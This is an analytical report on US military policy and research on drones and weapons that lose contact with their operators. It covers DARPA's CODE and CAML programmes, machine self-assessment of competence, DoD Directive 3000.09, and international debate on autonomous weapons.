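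According to the Board, people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and the software contains limits set by its designers. When a machine is out of contact, those limits are the only supervision it has. The Board recommended better testing and training to address commanders' and operators' lack of trust. It noted that the autonomous systems then in the field had bypassed formal testing because they were urgently needed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

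### Anti-access reaches the vision

The next integrated roadmap covered 2013 to 2038 and appeared around the end of 2013. By then the Joint Chiefs had issued the Joint Operational Access Concept, and the department had begun shifting its attention towards Asia. The roadmap included A2/AD in its vision for unmanned systems, though in cautious terms.

The roadmap called for future systems to become "untethered from human interaction", which could serve either of two purposes. A commander short of staff wants a machine that doesn't need constant attention but can still be contacted. A commander facing jammers may be unable to contact it at all. Software that lets one pilot manage four aircraft would help the first commander, but if the aircraft still relied on the pilot for help, all four would stop when the second commander lost contact.

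The 2013 roadmap also acknowledged that the pathways to greater autonomy had not been identified. The argument from lost links had therefore become part of the department's official vision before anyone had a plan for acting on it. A roadmap can reasonably state a goal before engineers know how to achieve it, but the 2013 document is not evidence that the goal was close.

The biggest change between 2011 and 2013 was in the expected enemy. The 2005 roadmap had already described the danger to datalinks and GPS, and nothing in these documents suggests that engineers discovered anything new about jamming between 2011 and 2013. Iran's capture of the RQ-170 in December 2011 and the Texas spoofing test of June 2012 may have helped make the danger vivid, but the change in strategy is enough to explain the new emphasis.

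### The closest approach, 2016 and 2017

The Defense Science Board returned to autonomy in 2016, in the study that warned about using people to make up for a machine's limits. The study named six challenges that autonomy could help with, including intermittent communications, the need for very fast decisions, and danger to crews. Poor links had become a standard reason for autonomy, but still one of several.

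In the same study, the Board discussed what stops people from trusting autonomous systems. One barrier was a machine's lack of awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the Board mentioned jamming and GPS spoofing as related problems. Spoofing is the clearest example of why this awareness matters, because the receiver still appears to be working normally.

In these passages, the Board stated nearly the whole argument for self-assessment, leaving out only that the machine must judge its own competence *because* nobody else can do so during the outage. The Board gave a somewhat different reason, which was that a lack of self-awareness is an obstacle to adoption because commanders will hesitate to use a machine they don't trust.

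The two reasons require different evidence. A high average success rate in tests may reassure a commander before launch, but it doesn't help the drone detect unfamiliar conditions in flight. An office that wants to build trust can therefore fund testing and training and still leave a drone unable to detect trouble when it is out of contact.

The department's integrated roadmap for 2017 to 2042, published in 2018, adopted the Board's definition of autonomy, which bases a system's choices on its knowledge of the world, "itself" and the situation. Self-knowledge thus became part of the official meaning of autonomy, but a system needs little of it to meet the definition. A drone that measures its fuel and detects a failing engine has some knowledge of itself, as the health-management software of 2005 did. It is much harder for a drone to know that its identification of a vehicle is unreliable,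 and the word "itself" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

The 2017 roadmap was blunter about communications than its predecessors. It called network-centric approaches, in which forces fight by sharing information over a common network, unviable where an enemy denies the links. In 2005 the department had wanted aircraft such as the Global Hawk and Predator to be the backbone of such a network. As late as 2011 it had compared the dramatic change that autonomy could bring to the armed forces with "the introduction of 'net-centricity'".

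### Where the two claims came from

In Pentagon documents from 2005 to 2011, the case for autonomy rested mainly on saving people, conserving bandwidth and making faster decisions. Lost links were a serious argument only for underwater vehicles. They became an important argument for aircraft after 2012, when the department had already been promoting autonomy for years.

This history is a reason to be a little suspicious of the argument from jamming, because an office that has long wanted autonomy to save labour has an incentive to welcome a second reason for it. The argument can still be sound even though it came late, and evidence from Ukraine shows that the danger is real. The history is more useful for predicting what kind of autonomy a programme is likely to deliver. If the main purpose is to save labour, designers can assume that the aircraft will usually be able to reach an operator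 for help, and they may never test it properly without a communications link.

The demand for self-assessment came mostly from concerns about testing and trust, as the 2011 warning about software that may "fail badly" and the Board's two studies show. Testers can't try every situation a machine might meet, whether or not it has a working link, but losing the link makes the problem more urgent. The 2016 study came closest to combining these ideas, but it left readers to draw the conclusion.

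The separation also had a practical reason. Communications engineers improve datalinks, and evaluators test software. Self-assessment without a link needs both groups, because someone has to cut the connection during a test, put the machine in unfamiliar conditions and measure whether it recognises them. A roadmap that covers communications and autonomy in separate chapters, like that of 2011, makes neither group clearly responsible for this work.

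### After the roadmaps

The 2017 edition seems to have been the last public integrated roadmap. Since then, policy has appeared mostly in service strategies, announcements and memoranda, which makes it harder to trace a continuous argument. The Navy and Marine Corps' 2021 Unmanned Campaign Framework aimed to make unmanned systems a trusted and integral part of their forces, continuing the emphasis on trust in the Board's studies.

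From 2023, Pentagon leaders put more weight on numbers and speed. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative and presented thousands of cheap autonomous systems as an answer to China's advantage in mass. That November, the department promised better and faster decisions in its data and AI strategy. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on "drone dominance" to get small drones to units quickly and have them treated as consumables.

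In 2005, the Office of the Secretary of Defense had already encouraged treating some unmanned aircraft as consumables, because buying replacements could cost less than maintaining old aircraft for decades. Like any plan to rely on cheap drones, this approach also weakens the case for self-assessment.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command will have "service-like authorities" and will help all the armed forces adopt autonomous and robotic systems quickly. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and promised to combine buying equipment with using it in operations. He also announced new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

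The reasons in Vincent's account did not include jamming or lost links, although General Caine had warned commanders about jamming two weeks earlier. The emphasis on adaptation is still relevant. Russian forces needed only weeks to adapt their jammers to Excalibur, and an organisation that can change a drone's radio or retrain its recognition software equally fast will be surprised less often. But these changes happen between flights, so a drone that encounters a new decoy while out of contact has only the software it took off with.

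The command does not exist yet. Hegseth set a target date of 1 October 2027, and the department needs legislation from Congress first. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it, led by Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Vincent reports that the team will test a way of buying equipment that puts operators in direct contact with companies and gives units near the front more control over decisions and money. Those units will be among the first to see how a new drone behaves under jamming, so the arrangement could produce useful evidence if someone records the flights on which the drone's assessment of its own abilities was wrong.

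## Have Pentagon programmes built machines that work alone and know their limits?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded machines that work without their operators and machines that assess their own competence, but in separate programmes. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) developed software that lets a group of aircraft continue a mission after losing contact with its commander. Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) developed software that estimates how well a machine will do a task and reports the estimate to a person. No published test seems to have combined the two, although parts of the two programmes would fit together.

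### Sharing tasks when the commander is out of reach

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), an invitation to companies, argued that most existing unmanned aircraft and missiles were poorly suited to future wars, in which the agency expected jamming and moving targets. Missiles couldn't adapt to a changing situation, and drones depended on large crews and on distant systems for navigation and communication. Jamming was therefore a reason for CODE from the start, along with the familiar goal of using fewer people.

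CODE was meant to upgrade aircraft the services already owned. According to DARPA's *CODE*, each aircraft would continuously evaluate its own state and surroundings, and the group would recommend joint actions for one supervisor to approve or reject. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) adds that the programme also aimed to use less bandwidth. The aircraft could send each other target positions instead of video.

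The aircraft would also make up for each other's weaknesses. One with a long-range sensor could guide another to a target, and one with a good position fix could help a nearby aircraft that had lost GPS. Several could view the same object from different angles to identify it more accurately, which gives some protection against mistakes when no person is watching.

All this requires the aircraft to stay in contact with each other, which is easier than reaching a distant operator. In the earlier jamming example, a drone 2 km from the jammer received the jamming signal 810 times more strongly than its commands. For a message from another drone 1 km away, also transmitting at 1 watt, the ratio would be only 2.5. A group can therefore keep exchanging messages in places where none of its members can receive the commander's signal.

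### What was real in the desert tests

Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon first flew the software on the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light propeller drone, at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work (DARPA, *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2018).

The harder tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they searched for expected and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences, without communications or GPS for long periods. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew four runs. DARPA (2019) reports up to 14 virtual aircraft, while *APL Researchers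 Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*, from Johns Hopkins APL, which built the test system, reports 24.

DARPA reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives even when cut off, whereas earlier drones would have reverted to their last programmed mission. But it published no success rate or error count. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for.

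The jamming at China Lake was simulated too, as Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017) explain in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*. Software on the ground placed an imaginary jammer on the map, and software on each aircraft deleted or delayed incoming messages when the aircraft came too close. To simulate the loss of GPS, the test system gave CODE a position that drifted further and further from the true one.

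For safety, the autopilot kept the true GPS position. If CODE's position was 200 metres too far east, all its waypoints would be too, and an autopilot with true GPS would fly exactly to those misplaced points. On an aircraft that was really jammed, the autopilot would have the same position error as CODE, and the two errors would cancel. The test system would therefore move each waypoint 200 metres west before passing it to the autopilot.

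This was a clever way to test decisions without endangering the aircraft or jamming anyone else's GPS. It gives good evidence that the software could cope with missing messages and a drifting position, but much less about real receivers under jamming, because the laboratory tests described earlier showed that they can behave more strangely.

CODE also had to recognise when it had lost GPS, which Scheidt and colleagues call one of the programme's key capabilities. This is a form of self-assessment, but it covers only position. For the later tests, they planned to give CODE simulated targets as finished detections, bypassing the aircraft's recognition software. Such a test can show how well a team divides up its targets, but not whether the recognition software would mistake a tractor for a launcher.

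The fallback at China Lake didn't depend on CODE's judgement either. If the real control link failed for longer than a set time, a switch disconnected CODE, even though it was designed for lost links, and the aircraft returned to its established lost-link procedure. That was a sensible precaution with an experimental system. DARPA did not mention in its announcements about the Yuma tests whether the switch was still there.

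### Where the software went

DARPA arranged to hand CODE to Naval Air Systems Command in 2019, which was to offer it to the other services. On 28 October 2020, General Atomics used it to fly a jet-powered Avenger drone for over two hours in a simulated search for other aircraft. Five of the six aircraft in the group were virtual and an operator set the objectives, according to the company's aircraft division (GA-ASI, 2020). The company's president called the flight a step towards missions with less operator input, "to support optimal manning". The software was still in use after the programme ended, but the company promoted it mainly as a way to save labour, the older reason for autonomy in the Pentagon's roadmaps.

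The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), designed to rely less on datalinks, GPS and surveillance aircraft, entered service sooner. DARPA and the Navy began developing it in 2009. In a 2013 test, it flew a planned route for about half the distance, then used its own sensors to find a moving target ship and hit it. In 2018, the Air Force declared it ready for early use on the B-1B bomber.

LRASM must identify its target with confidence because it can't fly home. If it can't confirm that it has found the right ship, its safest fallback is to dive into the sea, which wastes an expensive missile but hurts nobody. Its detailed test results are classified, and no public data show how often it would detect its own mistakes under jamming.

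### What CAML machines had to report

DARPA announced CAML on 31 January 2019, a few weeks before CODE's final demonstration. CAML was run by a different office from CODE, and its first contracts came that September, too late for CODE to use the results while DARPA still ran it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a four-year plan of three years of research and one of demonstrations. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems shared $20.9 million.

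According to the solicitation, as summarised in DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a system had to do three things:

1. Remember the conditions it had met, such as darkness or rain.
2. Summarise its own behaviour as strategies and identify what triggered them. DARPA's example was "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
3. Combine the two into a statement of how it would do the task and how well it expected to perform.

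In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), programme manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

The number of attempts matters because a short record can mislead. A car with a true accuracy of 74% would still get ten out of ten right about 5% of the time, but a car with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 99 out of 100 right only about once in 3,000 tries. If the second car's record covers close to 100 attempts, it is the better choice, provided the earlier nights were like this one.

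The passenger in this example can read both reports, and DARPA's whole public case for CAML assumed that such a person would be present. The agency argued that people need to trust machines before they will treat them as partners. The solicitation listed three uses for the reports, which were choosing which machine to send, deciding how much autonomy to give it, and adapting its behaviour to the conditions. It did not list lost links, although the third use would still make sense without a link.

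DARPA did make one choice that suits a machine out of contact. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, the agency would score the machine's statements on their accuracy rather than on what people thought of them, and an accurate statement is as useful to a flight computer as to a person. But Israelsen and colleagues point out that it is generally difficult to tell whether such a statement is correct. It is harder still if the machine acts on its own statements, because when a drone turns back whenever it expects to fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed. A high score would also show only that a statement was accurate, not that the machine would have acted sensibly on it.

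### The published results

BAE's MindfuL system shows most clearly what CAML produced. One sample statement in BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020) describes a machine that has avoided obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and ends with "manual override recommended".

Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) explains how the system recognises an unfamiliar scene. It sorts what the sensors detect into topics such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny", then calculates the relative entropy between the present mix and past experience. The standard formula sums p × ln(p/q) over all topics, where p is a topic's share now and q is its share in the past. Suppose past experience was 90% sun and 10% rain. A flight with 80% sun and 20% rain scores 0.04,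 and one with 10% sun and 90% rain scores 1.76. If the score is high enough, the system alerts the operator.

An aircraft could run this check without a link because the monitor needs only the sensor data the aircraft already collects. BAE said it could store a year's experience of video in less than 2 terabytes.

Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report BAE's results with a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and used half of them to train a neural network to judge the distance to obstacles. The car had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The competency software then predicted how the network would behave.

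| Measure | What it tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Whether the software identified the conditions that affect performance | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicted the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a spread of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Whether performance fell within the predicted range | 80% with a few broad combinations of conditions, 99% with the full detail |

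These scores are high, but the engineers chose the conditions and a simulator generated them. War would be harder for both the planner and the monitor, because an enemy would create conditions that nobody had put in the simulator. Planer and Sierchio give no results for such conditions.

Other work on the same problem also stayed mostly in simulation. *IxDRL* (2023), from SRI, aimed to give human operators a fuller picture of software agents' competence. It analysed agents that controlled a simulated hopping robot and played the video games Breakout and StarCraft II. Charles River Analytics planned to start in a drone simulator and then move its agent to a wheeled robot.

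The original plan for CAML called for final demonstrations on military platforms. In March 2023 the Pentagon's test office still listed the project and described its benefit as insight for human operators (DOT&E, *CAML*, 2023). DARPA's *CAML* now marks the programme as complete but gives no results, so it is unclear whether the demonstrations took place or how they went.

### A report that nobody can receive

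A recommendation of manual override is useless to a drone that has lost its link, but the accuracy estimate behind it is still useful, partly for planning before take-off. If a drone has been 80% accurate in rain, planners can keep it away from rain or send a different one. This helps only with conditions they can forecast.

The drone itself can use the estimate in flight. With the values in the earlier worked example, a drone with a 0.8 chance of success should fly home if it can do so safely, but continue if the fallback would mean capture. Someone would have to replace "manual override recommended" with a rule that takes the fallback into account.

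Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) tested something close to this with DARPA funding in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*. A simulated robot had to deliver cargo to any one of three places while avoiding craters and dust. It estimated its chance of success for each place and headed for the best. In some runs, the obstacles moved after ten steps, but the robot's map stayed the same. One version of the robot kept to its first choice. Another used the same kind of check as the wheeled robot described earlier. It compared the craters and dust in view with what it expected, and chose again when the difference was too large.

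Over 100 attempts each, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than the one that didn't when obstacles were moved. There was no difference when the obstacles stayed in place. No operator took part in the decision, so this is the closest published link between the two lines of DARPA's work. The test was easy, however, because the robot's model of the world matched the simulation exactly apart from the moved obstacles, and its fallback was an equally good delivery point.

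A drone in a group could also send the report to its neighbours. CODE let aircraft divide tasks among themselves after losing contact with their commander, and CAML's estimates could help decide which aircraft takes each task. Suppose an aircraft with a camera has a 0.7 chance of correctly identifying a target through haze, and one with a better sensor has a 0.95 chance. With the earlier payoffs, giving the task to the second aircraft earns an average of 5, while giving it to the first loses an average of 20.

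This works only if both aircraft are well calibrated. If the first one reports 0.97, it gets the task, even if that figure is too high. Giving each task to the aircraft that reports the highest confidence tends to favour overconfident ones, so a group needs good calibration even more than a single drone does. The same confidence figure must also mean the same thing on every aircraft, which is harder to achieve when different companies write the software.

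### Thousands of drones, and wingmen

The Pentagon's programmes of 2025 and 2026 have put more effort into numbers, speed and interchangeable software. The Replicator initiative was to field thousands of cheap systems within two years. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose companies to provide supporting software, some to keep command networks working under disruption and some to coordinate large groups of drones. The first kind is meant to improve links and the second to provide teamwork like CODE's, but self-assessment was not a stated aim of either. Replicator's public target was a number of deliveries, which doesn't show how the drones behave when jammed, and the Pentagon kept some of the models secret.

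The Air Force wants at least 1,000 drone wingmen, officially called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with its fighters. Losey (2025), in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*, reported that remote pilots had flown General Atomics' YFQ-42A on its first flight in August 2025. Anduril planned to have on-board software fly its YFQ-44A from take-off to landing, but on a preplanned route and with people overseeing it from the ground. This is automation as the term is used here, because the route leaves the aircraft little to decide.

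By February 2026, RTX Collins and Shield AI had begun semi-autonomous flights with software built to a common government design, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) presents the flights as proof that several companies can supply the hardware and software. The Air Force was therefore testing compatibility, not whether a wingman can manage alone. The common design could be a good place to require every supplier to report confidence in the same way, so that a pilot or another drone could compare the reports.

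In a similar Navy effort, Shield AI's software controlled two jet-powered target drones in a mixture of real and simulated surroundings, the approach CODE had used (NAVAIR, 2026). General Atomics and the Air Force are also improving the links. In a demonstration on 24 February 2026, an Avenger standing in for a wingman used a datalink through satellites in low orbit (GA-ASI, 2026). If the services have measured how wingmen perform under heavy jamming, the results are probably secret.

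### Finding somewhere to be jammed

The best public account of recent American drones under jamming comes from a trial that DIU held near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, in June 2025. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reported that five companies brought drones and radios to test them against attacks on their navigation and control links. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before.

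Many of the drones struggled at first to keep hold of targets and follow their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Several improved over the four days. DIU officials said that such results were normal for prototypes and that they wanted to see whether the companies could return the next day with a better solution.

Companies get few such chances because jamming GPS or radio signals can affect aircraft and phones well beyond a test range. A programme therefore needs approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. DIU set up a team that summer to find ways around these obstacles. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, wanted engineers and soldiers to test together in the field "all the time".

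In June 2025, DIU also announced Project G.I., a prize challenge for unmanned systems that could help small units work with little bandwidth and disrupted links. The selected companies were to give live demonstrations with military operators, and the best could win funding or contracts.

In Albon's account, the Alaska trial tested whether products were ready for the services to develop or buy, and the competition was meant to find drones that make small units more effective. Neither aim requires a drone to recognise its own failures, but with little extra effort both events could measure whether drones do. When a drone lost its target in Alaska, it either registered the loss or flew on without detecting it. If each company had to record its drone's confidence every second, testers could later compare those records with where the drone was and what it was actually following.

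## What may a weapon do when its operator cannot be reached?

An American drone that loses its link during an attack may finish attacking the target its operator chose. It may not choose a new one by itself unless senior officials have approved the weapon for that purpose. The US Department of Defense set this rule in November 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and has since rewritten the directive. The directive binds only the department, so it doesn't apply to Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, for example.

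The department classifies a weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may track them, time the shot and steer. By this test, a drone could fly for hours and choose its own route but still be semi-autonomous.

### The clause on lost communications

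The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* addressed lost links in one sentence. It required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. The same limit applied whether a drone still received occasional commands or none at all.

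A weapon designed to find new targets after losing its communications link was still allowed if two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The phrase "specific target groups" limits what an operator can choose in advance. The department's current glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. So an operator who expects jamming can't set a semi-autonomous drone before take-off to search for all tanks of a given model.

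### The 2023 revision

In January 2023 the Department of Defense replaced its 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which omits the sentence on lost communications. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most when a link fails.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses its link | Its design must prevent it from attacking targets the operator hasn't selected | No separate rule, but it avoids senior review only if it has no autonomous mode |
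| Weapon can't complete an attack as people intended | It must stop or ask the operator if it can't finish in the intended time | The same, but the limits also cover area and other conditions |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defensive weapons that need no senior review | Those defending crewed installations, or on board the crewed platforms they defend | Also those located away from the people they protect, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
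| Waiver for urgent military need | Can't cover the legal review | The waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

The definitions preserve most of the old rule. A drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, confirms this reading of the new wording in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He considers the essence of the review process largely unchanged.

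The new wording is weaker in one respect, because the exemption now depends on how people *intend* the weapon to function. Suppose a drone's software can find tanks by itself, but the unit is told to use it only on tanks the pilot has marked. The 2012 sentence required a design that would prevent a new attack after the link failed, and testers could check this by cutting the link. Under the 2023 text, the department could argue that the drone has no intended autonomous mode and so needs no senior review. The deletion removed a clear, testable requirement, though it probably wasn't meant to give drones more freedom.

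The change in the rules for supervised weapons may matter more. Scharre points out that the old directive kept people beside these weapons, where they could shut one down by hand if it malfunctioned. The department can now put a supervised air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without senior review, but the supervisor then needs a communications link to shut it down.

The department defines a supervised weapon as one that its operators can stop even when it fails, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, the weapon would have to stop firing by itself whenever the link dropped, since nobody could order it to. That would protect an airliner that strayed too close, but it would also let an enemy disarm the ship by jamming the link.

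The 2023 text also in effect requires a weapon to assess itself. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from its operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack, and to do that it has to detect that it has exceeded a limit. Without GPS, a time limit is easier to check than a boundary. "Other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could include smoke or a crowd, which are much harder to detect.

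However, the directive doesn't demand the most cautious fallback. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not as "never engaging targets".

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of the policy after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

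According to the summary of the memorandum in Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim of the update is to make autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A weapon out of contact can follow only the orders it received before the link failed, so the update will need to define how long those orders remain valid.

Some members of Congress want firmer limits. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats worried the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Such a provision would leave open whether a person has to exercise that authority during the attack or can do so before launch.

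Outsiders can't tell how the Defense Department applies its rules to particular weapons. In 2023 a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any specific system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore might not know if the department had approved or rejected a weapon that searches for targets after losing its communications link.

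### Thirty seconds without a link

Suppose the link to a small American attack drone fails just as its pilot marks a tank 750 metres from the drone. At 25 metres a second, the drone will hit the tank in 30 seconds. Ten seconds later, a civilian bus appears on the road, 200 metres from the tank and driving towards it at 10 metres a second. The bus will reach the tank just as the drone does. Assume the explosion endangers anyone within 20 metres.

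The directive allows the drone to continue towards the tank because the pilot selected it, but not to switch to a second tank further up the road. The drone counts as semi-autonomous, so its designers need a legal review but not a senior review. The senior review is the only step in the directive that specifically covers whether the weapon's design accounts for risks to "non-targets", such as the bus.

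The directive doesn't settle whether the drone should continue once the bus appears, though the law of war does in part. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But a pilot who has lost the video feed can't see the bus, and if only the command link has failed, the pilot may see the bus approach and be unable to intervene.

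A simple tracker would fly on. A drone that could break off would need answers to three questions.

The first question is whether the new object is a civilian vehicle, which depends on recognition software with all the weaknesses described earlier. The second is whether the bus will be too close to the tank when the drone arrives, 20 seconds after the bus appears. At 10 metres a second, the bus is within 20 metres of the tank from 18 to 22 seconds after it appears. At 7 metres a second, it would still be 60 metres away when the drone arrives. A 30% error in the speed estimate is therefore enough to change the answer.

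The third question is whether the harm would be excessive. This depends on how much the tank matters, which a commander has to judge. A drone can only apply a rule that people set beforehand, such as breaking off whenever a probable civilian vehicle will be within 20 metres. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example, it would need 90% confidence that the bus will be clear.

The drone has about 16 seconds to decide. A turn away at a 45-degree bank has a radius of 64 metres, and a one-second delay adds 25 metres, so the drone has to begin breaking off about 89 metres from the tank, or 3.6 seconds before impact.

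It could then circle and attack again after the bus has passed, because the pilot's choice of target still stands. But it would first have to find the same tank. If two identical tanks are parked side by side and the drone can't tell which one the pilot marked, either could be a target nobody selected. A drone that can't detect this ambiguity will attack one of them anyway.

An operator's choice of target has little time to go out of date in thirty seconds. But the department also counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 2.8 km of its last known position after three minutes, and within 28 km after half an hour. The area to search is then a hundred times larger and probably contains more ships other than the target.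 The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, even though the operator's choice has become a less reliable guide to what it will hit.

### Letting the weapon choose

Those who want weapons to choose targets after losing contact point to missions such as the search for mobile missile launchers, where it isn't enough for a weapon to finish an attack that a person has already chosen. If an aircraft needs permission to attack, the enemy can protect the launchers by jamming its communications. A commander who sends the aircraft into an area known to contain launchers has already exercised some judgement. An ordinary missile may also be worse for civilians, since one fired at a launcher's last known position will hit whatever is there when it lands.

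This is a good argument that the mission requires autonomous engagement. Whether the mission is acceptable depends on how often the aircraft would attack the wrong vehicle, and a search gives it many chances to do so. Suppose its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a launcher, and ten civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre. An aircraft that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours may examine 2,000 civilian vehicles and mistake 20 of them for launchers. An operator with a working link could reject most of these, but without the link the aircraft will probably attack a civilian vehicle unless it finds a real launcher early.

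If the aircraft searches only 2 square kilometres for ten minutes, it meets about three civilian vehicles, and the chance of a mistake falls to about 3%. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that governments adopt limits of this kind. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present.

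Planners can set these limits before launch, so they don't require a link. But the ICRC also recommended effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon can't meet that condition while it is cut off. On the strictest reading, commanders shouldn't use a weapon to find targets at all if they expect to lose contact with it. A looser reading would allow this for a few minutes against, say, warships in a small area of sea, where a supervisor would have little to correct.

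The two sides also describe the human role differently. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Scharre says the 2023 revision left unchanged. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then lose contact. The ICRC calls for "meaningful human control", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and it is harder to argue that someone controls a weapon they can no longer stop. Much of the legal dispute about lost links is about whether a decision before launch is enough.

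### Strategic reasons for a link

Some people want to keep a communications link to the weapon for reasons other than law or ethics. In a September essay for RealClear, *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, Schwencke (2026) presented the preference for a human "on the loop" as "more than a normative one". A person on the loop watches the weapon and can intervene, but doesn't have to approve each attack.

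A weapon that is out of contact can work perfectly and still do serious harm, because it can't receive new information. If two governments agree a ceasefire while an aircraft is three hours into a search, the aircraft won't get the order to stop, and its attack could restart the war. A commander may also learn after launch that friendly troops have moved into the search area. Self-assessment wouldn't help, since the weapon has no way to detect that its orders are out of date.

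This is a strong reason to spend money on links that are hard to jam, and to have a weapon check for new orders whenever it can. A commander could also set a time limit after which each weapon must make contact or return. But a weapon that always needs its link gives the enemy a reason to attack that link, so the argument is weakest for the heavily jammed missions that prompted the demand for autonomy.

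### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. They have made little progress on what a weapon may do when it loses contact with its operator. They haven't even agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

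The closest they have come is a 2023 agreement by the convention's expert group that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits, like the ICRC's similar ones, would still apply after a weapon lost its link. Papers that the United States and its allies submitted to the talks also suggested self-deactivation or self-destruct mechanisms. These could work without a link, but unless the mechanism is just a timer, the weapon would have to recognise when to trigger it.

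The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty based on such ideas. According to JURIST, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The convention works by consensus, so either country could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

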